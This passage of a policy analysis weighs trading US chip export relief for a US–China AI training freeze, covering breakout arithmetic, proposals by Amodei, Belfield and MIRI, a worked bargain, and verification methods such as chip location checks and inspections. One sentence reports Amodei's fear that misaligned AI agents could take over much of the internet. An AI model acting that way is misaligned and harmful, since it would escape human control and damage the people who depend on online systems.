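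American companies would bear part of the loss in foreign markets. IFP's worst case is that China buys more chips than it needs at home and Chinese cloud companies use the surplus to win foreign customers from American ones. Anthropic describes a similar result, in which American chips serve Chinese users and Huawei can export more of its own. Nvidia would gain tens of billions of dollars in sales, so the United States as a whole would lose less than its cloud companies and AI developers.

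The military effect of relief is harder to judge. Anthropic writes that China's armed forces already buy commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. These uses probably need few chips compared with a consumer service, and Beijing can supply the military first, so relief would mainly add to the chips available to civilians. Cyber operations may be an exception, because a government that runs a hundred thousand copies of a model to search for weaknesses in foreign software will probably find more than one that runs ten thousand. A freeze would not prevent such searches, and extra chips would make them cheaper.

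Most forms of freeze would also let developers keep running small experiments, and more chips would allow more of them. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in methods, because laboratories with more chips can test more ideas. Chinese developers who found better methods during the freeze could use them once it ended.

### The cost if the freeze collapses

If the freeze ended, China could immediately use the extra chips for training. The more chips it already had, the less time the extra ones would save. Adding 2 million chips to a stock of 1 million would shorten the Chinese run by 193 days. Adding them to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates would shorten it by 43 days, from 103 to 60.

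The smaller loss could still do more damage. If the United States needs 60 days to prepare and 26 to train, it cannot finish before a Chinese run that takes less than 86 days, even if it discovers the breakout on the first day. China would need about 3.4 million chips to train that fast. By ChinaTalk's estimate, it could add roughly 600,000 chips before reaching that number, and the H200 licences alone could supply them. If the November rule took away all the rented compute, China would have about 1.8 million chips and could add about 1.5 million.

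These calculations overstate the danger from China. To pool every chip, Beijing would have to take them from Alibaba, Moonshot and dozens of other users, and foreign observers would notice the loss of service. Pooling would also be difficult because many of the chips are of different makes and spread over many sites. A more realistic run, using a third of China's 2.8 million chips, would take 310 days. If relief added 2 million chips, a run using a third of the larger stock would still take about 180 days.

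The United States could also shorten its own preparation. Cutting it from 60 days to 10 would add 50 days of warning, more than the 43 that a gift of 2 million chips would take away from ChinaTalk's baseline. But the United States would have to keep a training team and a large cluster ready, and Beijing could reasonably see that as preparation for a breakout.

Better methods would add to the effect of relief. A Chinese team with 3 million chips that needed only a third of the usual number of operations would finish in 32 days, 6 days longer than an American run with the old methods. If the agreement broke down, the worst combination for the United States would therefore be chip relief followed by a long freeze in which China improved its methods.

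### Does denying compute still keep the models apart?

Relief carries all these costs only if chips matter to the American lead, and several analysts think they matter less than they did. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, only partly because of smuggling. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, concludes that controls slow China without stopping it, citing developers such as DeepSeek that adapted to the shortage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud services and innovation.

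Anthropic's own figures give this view some support. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind". If a compute advantage of six to one or more has produced a lead of several months, reducing it to four to one might not shorten the lead much.

Anthropic replies that Chinese developers stayed close by using smuggled and rented American chips and by distilling American models. It thinks an American lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible if Washington closed both routes, but it gives no calculation for that figure. Feith adds that Chinese executives complain openly about the shortage of compute and that brokers take great risks to smuggle chips. That confirms the shortage, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between American and Chinese models, which could stay the same even if Chinese companies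 struggled to serve their customers.

If the sceptics are right, relief would do the United States little harm, but it would probably also do little to secure a freeze, since Beijing would have less reason to accept one in exchange for chips it could do without. Their argument is weakest in a breakout. Chinese developers can now learn from stronger American models, but if both countries had stopped at the same level, a developer who wanted to go further would have no stronger model to copy and would have to rely on its own methods and chips.

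## What role do proposals for a halt give to chip exports, and which reasoning holds up?

Any plan for a freeze therefore has to settle how many chips China may buy. Some proposals would keep the chip controls throughout, so that American companies can slow down. Others would allow sales once China accepted limits on training and let inspectors in. Washington could also ease the controls first to build trust.

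### Keeping the controls so that the leader can slow down

The plan that Chinese officials and commentators attacked in September would pace AI development, not freeze it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators, with much the same access as employees, to confirm that they have done so. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and compliance can be verified.

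Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei would not trade chips for China's cooperation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures he favours: no sales of advanced chips, action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and a democratic lead "as large as possible". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, adds chipmaking equipment to the list and quotes his reason for limiting any slowdown to the size of the American lead. He argues that if American projects slowed for longer, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them, take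 the risks the Americans were avoiding, and perhaps give Beijing military dominance through, for example, AI-driven drones.

Amodei (2026) repeated in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, identifies three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

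The controls matter so much to this plan because American developers can delay more dangerous models by at most the length of their lead without falling behind, however they spread the slowdown. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, meaning that they would reach today's American level in six months. If the Americans stop, they lose their lead in six months. If they continue at half speed, China draws level after a year, and by then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress instead of twelve. Either way, they have delayed more dangerous models by six months.

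The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants therefore requires a lead of the same length, which Anthropic thinks tighter controls might produce. On this reasoning, the controls make the slowdown possible, and relief would shorten it. The weak point is that uncalculated estimate, since the present lead may allow a slowdown of only several months.

The plan's aims also conflict. Each month of delay uses up a month of the lead, so American companies can keep the lead "as large as possible" only by not slowing down. If they used all of it, the two countries would be level when the slowdown ended, and the Americans' only remaining advantage would be their larger stock of chips.

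The arithmetic is probably unfair to Amodei because it assumes that China moves at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from stronger American models, they would slow down too once those models stopped improving, and the delay could be longer than the American lead.

Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. If Chinese developers took similar precautions, American developers could delay their work by more than their lead without leaving the riskiest work to less careful rivals. The military worry would remain, because a careful Chinese developer could still overtake them.

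It is also unclear what Beijing would gain from joining Amodei's last step, since American companies would already be slowing down under the earlier steps. Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons. Neither government would need a concession to sign such a treaty, because neither wants terrorists to have those weapons. A halt on training is different because each side hopes to gain from continuing.

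In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound. But he thinks that leading with them when proposing a partnership gains material leverage but loses political room. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he concedes that it did not cover leaders, who would make the decision. He would start with what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms.

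Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause in AI development that included all the relevant parties. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason disappears if China stops as well. If Amodei would not favour a joint pause, the size of the chip concession needed to get one hardly matters to him. If he would, his objection to selling chips becomes a question of how much to concede and how to verify the pause.

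### Chips as the reward for safeguards

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University, proposed using access to chips as an incentive two years before Amodei's essay. Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states without International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, including inspections. Belfield imagines an International AI Agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country without a certificate. A country that later came into compliance could start buying.

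Belfield wrote that the controls at the time cut off all access to advanced chips, and that his scheme would at least give China "a path for loosening" them. Washington now licenses the H200, so the scheme could offer China only chips stronger than the H200, such as Blackwells.

Belfield did not expect China to join at the start because of general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the controls and American fears of espionage. He thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely, with access to chips used to keep them compliant. That makes the plan a weaker model for a deal with Beijing than its nuclear precedents suggest.

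The agreement also requires less than a freeze. A certified country could keep training more capable models as long as it assessed the risks and submitted to tests. The same paper explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. If China accepted inspections while that project continued, it would get chips, but the American side would not have halted. To serve as a model for a freeze, the agreement would have to certify only countries that stopped training more capable models, and hold the American side to the same condition.

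Belfield argues that chips make good leverage because buyers cannot usefully stockpile them. New generations arrive so fast that a developer who loses access falls behind within a few years, or even months. This argument is strong while the frontier is moving but weaker under a freeze, when a chip bought in the first year can still run the permitted models in the fourth and nobody abroad is training better models. Buyers would still want new chips to serve more users and to replace old ones, since AI chips typically last only a few years. But threatening to stop sales would give a government less power over China during a freeze than Belfield's account implies.

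He also lists objections to his own plan, including that conditional access encourages smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and domestic chip production. In 2024 he could reply that most assessments found relatively little smuggling, but later estimates make that reply hard to defend. Another objection is that the plan divides countries into those that may hold a powerful technology and those that must ask for it. Critics say the same of the nuclear treaty, and Beijing already says it of the chip controls.

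His case is stronger on the supply side. Between 6 and 59 companies worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three suppliers, all in the United States or allied countries. A few governments could therefore run the agreement and open or close sales together.

### Chips inside a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far beyond human ability could lead to human extinction, has drafted a full treaty to prevent anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16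 H100-equivalents at a declared site that inspectors can enter. The treaty would also ban research that improves the methods behind frontier models.

On the assumptions used for the earlier breakout example, China's million chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 42 minutes. The limit would therefore mean nothing unless inspectors knew what the chips were doing, and this explains how the draft treats exports. Once a country has joined and opened its data centres, Scher and colleagues see less danger in letting it buy more chips. Their rules for sales are:

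- Members would normally get approval to buy AI chips from one another, and a technical body would track each chip.
- Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and the council would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty.
- Non-members would normally be refused both.

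Scher and colleagues call the ability to make and own chips without interference a positive incentive to join a halt. They are stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can make chips for many more. They especially fear that a country will join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. Their stricter position on equipment makes sense because, over a long freeze, equipment relief would reduce the American lead more than chip relief would.

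The draft matches Beijing's wishes much less well. Chipmaking equipment is probably the relief Beijing wants most, and the draft leaves it subject to an American veto. Beijing would also have a veto, and because the rule covers transfers within a member country as well as between members, it could block new machines for a factory on American soil. Washington would probably find that harder to accept than selling chips. But the veto would give China power over the growth of the American chip supply, which neither Amodei nor Belfield offers. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to stop either side from building up for a breakout.

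The draft does not settle how members would trade high-bandwidth memory. It would put memory factories under monitoring, but its rule on sales covers AI chips and the equipment for making them. Memory sold separately might count as an ordinary advanced chip, which members could trade freely. Huawei could then buy it to make its own chips, although inspectors would track those chips too. Scher and colleagues leave the definitions to an annex that negotiators would write later.

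Scher and colleagues also sketch one possible path of six stages from the present to the full treaty. The early stages consist of joint declarations, secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems and data centres, and advance notice of large training runs. In the next stage, the two governments would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. None of these stages includes any easing of export controls, and the open trade in chips begins only with the treaty, in the fourth stage.

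Members of the draft treaty would have 120 days after it took force to declare their clusters and move them into monitored sites, but the rule favouring chip sales would apply from the first day. A buyer could therefore ask for new chips before anyone had counted its old ones. The draft limits this danger by requiring two weeks' notice and approval for each transfer. Either council member could veto the approval, so Washington could refuse large shipments until the count was complete.

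Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They accept it because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if the two countries paused together without worldwide enforcement, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. Their plan would therefore redirect export controls from China to countries outside the treaty.

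Their ban on research also affects how dangerous relief would be. They cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued through a two-year freeze, the 10^28-operation run in the breakout example would need only a ninth as many operations. China's original million chips would then finish it in 32 days instead of 289, and every chip sold as relief would likewise become more dangerous. The trend might slow if developers could no longer test ideas in large runs, but a freeze that allowed research would have to account for this added risk.

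*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives export controls another role, as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would temporarily stop training above a threshold such as 10^25 operations. The export controls would stay in place for as long as the pause lasted. An international council would list the restricted chips, classify buyers and set how many chips each could purchase, and national agencies would issue the licences. Inspections and identifiers in the chips would show whether the buyer still had them.

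A quota system could support a bargain with Beijing, because the council could raise Chinese companies' allowances if their government kept to the halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues come close to this idea when they praise the nuclear treaty for trading limits on dangerous capabilities for safe access to useful ones. But they suggest the G7, the OECD or the United Nations as hosts for the council, and China belongs only to the United Nations. Their examples of places that might receive production quotas are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A regime built by those governments would look to Beijing like the present controls with more countries enforcing them.

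| Plan | What China would have to accept | What would happen to chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A joint slowdown, if anyone can verify it | The controls would stay and enforcement would tighten |
| Belfield | Certified national regulation of frontier AI, without a halt | The most advanced chips would become available after certification |
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on large training runs and some research, with inspections | Chip sales would normally win approval once the treaty took force, but equipment would need American and Chinese consent |
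| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A ceiling on training compute and the tracking of chips | Each buyer would need a licence and have a quota throughout the halt |

### A worked bargain

Invented numbers can show whether these arguments fit together. Suppose China values a freeze with the chip controls in place at 40 points and continued racing at 50, partly because it fears lock-in, while Washington values the same freeze at 60 and racing at 45. Suppose also that each point China gains from relief is a point Washington loses. Only the gaps between the numbers matter.

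China then needs relief worth at least 10 before it will sign, and Washington can give at most 15. Any amount in between leaves both better off than racing. The table uses 12.

| | Racing, with no deal | Freeze, controls kept | Freeze with relief worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50 | 40 | 52 |
| Washington | 45 | 60 | 48 |

So in at least one case, offering chips can secure a freeze that neither side could get otherwise. Amodei's plan rules this out by keeping the controls. On these numbers, the last step of his plan fails because China gets 40 for joining and 50 for staying out.

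The bargain also has to deter cheating. Suppose that China would gain 70 from secretly training a more capable model and escaping detection, and 30 if Washington caught it in time to respond. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 70 − 40*p* on average. Complying is worth 52, so China does better by complying only if *p* is above 45%.

Chips change this calculation because they would help China cheat. If the delivered chips made a secret run faster and raised the value of undetected cheating from 70 to 80, the average value of cheating would become 80 − 50*p*, and the required chance of detection would be 56%. China would probably also keep the chips after Washington caught it. If that raised the value of being caught from 30 to 36, the required chance would be 64%.

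| What the relief does for a cheat | Reward if undetected | Reward if detected | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 30 | 45% |
| Speeds up a secret run | 80 | 30 | 56% |
| Speeds up the run, and China keeps the chips | 80 | 36 | 64% |

Detection only counts if it comes in time, and relief also shortens the time available. In the earlier breakout example, a sale of 800,000 Blackwells moved the American deadline for discovering a secret run from day 203 to day 10. An inspection system might be very likely to find a forbidden run within six months but unlikely to find it within ten days. For large sales of new chips, a 56% chance of timely detection could therefore be much harder to reach than 45% was.

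The form of the concession matters more than its size. If Washington offered relief worth 15 in a form useless to China if it cheated, complying would be worth 55 to China and the required chance of detection would fall to about 38%. Among the chip controls, relief on remote access comes closest to this, because Washington can order an operator to cut off a customer. Lower tariffs would come closer still. Chips that China buys would still be useful to it if it cheated, so the plans that allow sales depend on monitoring, and Scher and colleagues are right to open sales only when inspections begin.

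The assumption that Washington loses as much from relief as China gains is convenient but often wrong. If Washington will give up at most 15 points and Beijing needs at least 10, no relief can work when Washington's loss is more than one and a half times what Beijing thinks the relief is worth. Memory sales could exceed that ratio while supply is short, because American chips make better use of the memory than Huawei's do. Washington loses little by allowing remote access, but Beijing discounts anything that an American official can withdraw. If Beijing counted such relief at half its face value, Washington would have to offer 20 points' worth to deliver the 10 that China needs. That could still be a good trade if the United States lost little by it.

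Threatening tighter export controls can partly substitute for offering relief. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. For example, if tighter restrictions would lower the value of racing to China from 50 to 45, the concession needed to secure a freeze would fall from 10 to 5. If they lowered it to 38, China would sign without any concession.

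That result depends on the freeze still being worth 40 to China. If being locked into second place made the freeze worth only 20, only a severe and credible threat would bring China to sign. Beijing could also retaliate. Kyle Chan told NDTV that China now has sharper ways to do so, such as its rare-earth controls, and that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. Retaliation would make racing less valuable to Washington too, giving both governments more reason to settle. But the last such escalation, in 2025, ended with each side withdrawing its newest restrictions and no limits on AI.

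A threat also works only until Washington carries it out. The November rule on remote access is already in force, and nobody is known to have offered to hold it back in return for restraint on AI. Washington could now bargain with it only by offering to lift it.

### Easing first, or stopping first

Beijing doubts that American relief will last, so one can reasonably argue for easing some controls before freeze negotiations to show that the United States keeps its promises. The objection is that easing gives up leverage. In the example, suppose Washington grants unconditional relief worth 12. China then has 52 if it joins the freeze and 62 if it does not, so it still needs another 10 to sign. The gap might widen, because extra chips are worth more to a country that is still training frontier models.

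Easing export controls first can still help Washington if it changes what Beijing expects. Suppose that relief worth 2 convinced China that Washington would keep its word, which raised the value China places on a freeze from 40 to 45. Washington would then have to concede another 5, for a total of 7 instead of 10. If it took relief worth 12 to produce the same confidence, the total would be 17, which is more than the freeze is worth to Washington. So the argument for easing first supports only small steps, and only if they earn China's trust.

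The H200 licences are the nearest thing to a test of whether easing export controls would win a concession. They brought no announced concession, but Trump never presented them as a gesture towards restraint on AI. They show that unconditional relief can go unanswered, but not that a deliberate gesture would fail.

Washington could instead make its gesture by stopping first, but Amodei's limit is most persuasive here. If American companies froze with no agreement and no plan to resume, China could openly keep training and overtake them. In the example, that might give China about the same 70 points as successful cheating, with no risk of punishment, so it would have no reason to sign for 52. To get China to stop too, the United States would have to be able to resume. Meanwhile, the American lead would shrink, leaving less time to reach an agreement.

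Scher and colleagues and Amodei agree on this but draw different conclusions. Amodei sees a short lead as a reason to protect the controls and slow down a little, while Scher and colleagues see it as a reason to bring China into a treaty quickly, even if that means giving up the lead. Who is right depends largely on whether Beijing would honour a treaty and whether others could detect a violation.

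The example also assumes that Washington prefers a freeze to racing, which the present administration does not. Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. If Washington valued racing at 65 and a freeze at 60, it would make no concession to get one, so no form of chip relief would help. Relief can make Beijing more willing to stop, but not Washington.

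A serious accident could change both governments' views. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After such an accident, China might value a freeze at 55 and racing at 50, and would then sign without any relief from export controls. Trading chips for a freeze therefore matters most when Washington is frightened and Beijing is less so, and would matter less after a disaster that frightened both. Washington has no reason to offer the trade while it wants to race.

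Beijing would also have a reason to hide its fears. If Chinese leaders privately preferred a freeze but knew that Washington would concede up to 15 to get their signature, they would benefit from continuing to say that development comes first. Public statements from Chinese advisers and newspapers could therefore reflect either real indifference or an opening position. American negotiators would have to guess how much China needed, and Beijing would find Washington's position just as hard to read. If Washington offered 8 and China needed 10, the offer would fail, and each side might conclude that the other had never been serious.

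## Could relief be made conditional, monitored and reversible?

If Washington eased controls in stages and could stop when China broke the freeze, neither government would have to guess so exactly what the other would accept. BIS can cancel a licence overnight, but that wouldn't remove the chips already in Chinese data centres, which will run for years.

### Which relief Washington could take back

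Rented access to chips is the easiest to withdraw. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, lost a Malaysian site in April when its landlord ended the contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. BIS has since put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A Chinese customer that lost access would still keep any model it had already trained and downloaded.

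BIS can suspend a licence at any time before delivery, and a seller can stop selling on its own. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it had licences to ship. After delivery, Washington can still withhold software updates, repairs and spare parts, which makes a chip less useful over months but does not switch it off.

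The United States has no practical way to recover delivered chips or stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The harm from delivered chips fades over several years as they wear out and newer ones outperform them. The harm from memory fades more slowly, because the stacks can be stored until Huawei builds them into processors.

Chipmaking equipment is harder still to take back, because a machine adds to the stock of chips every year it runs, and the engineers who learn to run it well keep that knowledge even if it breaks. But the machines need regular servicing, which gives Washington some control. Eastland reports that under the latest text of the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, whereas earlier drafts banned the work outright. If the bill passes, Washington could issue service permits for six months at a time. That would give Beijing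 the relief it probably wants most in a reversible form, though it might object to making concessions for servicing its factories now receive without asking.

### Checking where a chip is

A licence could require the buyer to prove that a chip is still where it is supposed to be. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared site visits, mailed-in parts, video calls, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all their criteria for accuracy and security, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

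In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise.

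In CSET's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

That ranking applies to smuggling, where Washington needs to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. A chip sold to China as relief would be there lawfully, and Washington would need to know which building it was in. CSET's best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a ping could not distinguish two data centres in one city, or parts of Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

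Even exact location data would not show how a chip was being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks could therefore help Washington enforce conditions on relief, but could not show whether China was keeping to a freeze.

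Location checks could also fail. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer for it from somewhere else. An owner could decline to install the software that makes the chip answer. Inspectors could treat a missing answer as suspicious, but they would then have to visit the site.

Monitoring technology exists in an early form. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software has been generally available since May 2026 and covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if most of those were Blackwells, they would make up roughly 1% of the compute the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia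 runs. Blackwell and newer chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The older generation that includes the H200 lacks that feature, so the software is weakest on the chip Washington has licensed for China.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. It also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

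Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that the lawmakers negotiating the annual defence bill have agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In March the American chip industry's association called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

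The act might not require pings. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets Commerce choose among several methods. Rehman adds that it calls for "periodic" inspections, though random ones would be harder to evade. A draft from eight months earlier (US House of Representatives, 2025) also accepted certificates from an American company that kept the chips under its own secure control.

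### Limits built into the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism could make relief reversible even after chips are delivered. In one design, each chip has an allowance of operations and stops working when it runs out, unless the owner loads a new signed licence. If each allowance lasted 90 days, relief would expire automatically unless it was renewed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. A chip could hold 10,000 small security blocks of 40,000 transistors each, which would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate guarantee processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that shows or prevents tampering, to monitor everything that goes in and out of the chip. The cheapest option would adapt counters that Nvidia already builds into the H100. Ansari considers this the weakest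 against a determined adversary, because the counters were designed for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's firmware.

A meter that only counts a chip's operations would not show whether the chip had trained a model or answered customers' queries. The guarantee processor could show more. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that compares the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared.

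Neither design is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough. If the work began in early 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one form of guarantee processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari found that on-chip metering still lacked a working prototype. A freeze that began soon would have to rely on other tools.

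### Registries of chips and data centres

A registry would list each chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors could check the list against the chips they found, and a missing or misplaced chip would be evidence of a breach. No government is known to keep a registry of all AI chips. The closest proposal comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which suggested that BIS require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip. That would cover new sales but not the chips already in China or any that Huawei makes.

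Smuggled chips would be the main problem in a Chinese declaration, because the companies that hold them would be admitting to breaking American law. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites reports that Chinese authorities often ignore this trade. Washington would probably get a more honest declaration if it promised not to punish anyone for chips that China declared on time.

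A new technique could help check such a list. Before training, a developer fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. The researcher Will Depue found that traces of this pattern can survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that he matched six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that his method was correct for 24 models whose hardware was already public.

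This would show that a company had used Blackwells, but not how many or where, and the chips might have been in a rented data centre abroad. It also works only on published models. A developer that wanted to hide its chips could keep the model private or generate the starting numbers on other hardware.

### Inspectors and their arithmetic

Physical inspection is the only tool that bears directly on training and that governments could use immediately. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and compare what they find with the registry. BIS makes some checks on buyers abroad, but no international body inspects AI data centres.

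Inspectors would need to do more than count chips, so Scher and Thiergart describe a further step called compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the logs. If inspectors can account for enough of the site's computing time, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

A stricter freeze is much harder to check, because inspectors must account for more of the chips' work. Under the assumptions of the earlier breakout example, 1 million H100-equivalents can do about 1.26×10^28 operations in a year. If the freeze limited each run to 10^28 operations, inspectors would need to account for only about a fifth of that work to rule out a violation within the year. If the limit were 10^26, they would have to account for more than 99%. Inspectors would also have to look at many small sites together, because developers are getting better at spreading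 one run over several data centres.

Software can help sort the jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but they were tested on operators who were not trying to fool them. Repeating sampled jobs is more reliable, but inspectors need the operator's code and data to do it. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, and no such data centre exists yet. None of these checks would cover a hidden cluster, because inspectors could visit only the sites they knew about.

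### Chips that can answer but not train

The US could also allow exports of chips configured to run models well for customers but train them badly. A large training run splits the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange updates, but running a trained model for users requires sending little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside.

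If each group had an outside link of 100 megabytes a second, sending 100,000 words of text a second would use about 1% of it. An update to a model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, would be two terabytes and take more than five and a half hours to send. Ten thousand updates would take over six years.

Developers could get around part of this limit by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. They could also use the chips to produce examples for training elsewhere, since the slow link could carry these. Rewiring the data centre would remove the limit, so it would need seals and visits. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing equipment would be enough, but nobody is known to have set up data centres this way under an agreement.

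The H20 is not a substitute for limiting the links between chips, because enough H20s together can still train a model. A link limit depends on how the chips are installed, so it could apply to H200s that Nvidia has already made.

### A schedule for releasing relief

The timetable below uses illustrative quantities, and no government has proposed one like it. It assumes that the freeze limits the size of training runs, that both countries keep to it, and that China has 1 million H100-equivalents on its own territory.

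| Stage | What happens first | What Washington then releases | What snapback recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 1 to 6 | Both countries agree to declare their chips and data centres, and inspectors visit a random sample | A promise to add no chip controls | All of it |
| 2. Months 7 to 12 | Data centres outside China agree to log their Chinese customers' work | Rented access to 500,000 H100-equivalents, in 90-day licences | All future access |
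| 3. Year 2 | China admits resident inspectors to named sites with slow outside links | 100,000 H200s each quarter, for those sites only | Chips not yet delivered |
| 4. Year 3 onwards | Two years pass without a serious breach | Licences for newer chips or memory, and six-month service permits for machines | Goods not yet delivered, and future servicing |

The relief in every stage would expire unless both governments' inspectors certified compliance. Washington could restore its controls without a new rule by not renewing licences. Six months is a short time for stage 1, since Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allows about a year for methods she considers near-term. If the declarations took longer, the later stages would have to wait.

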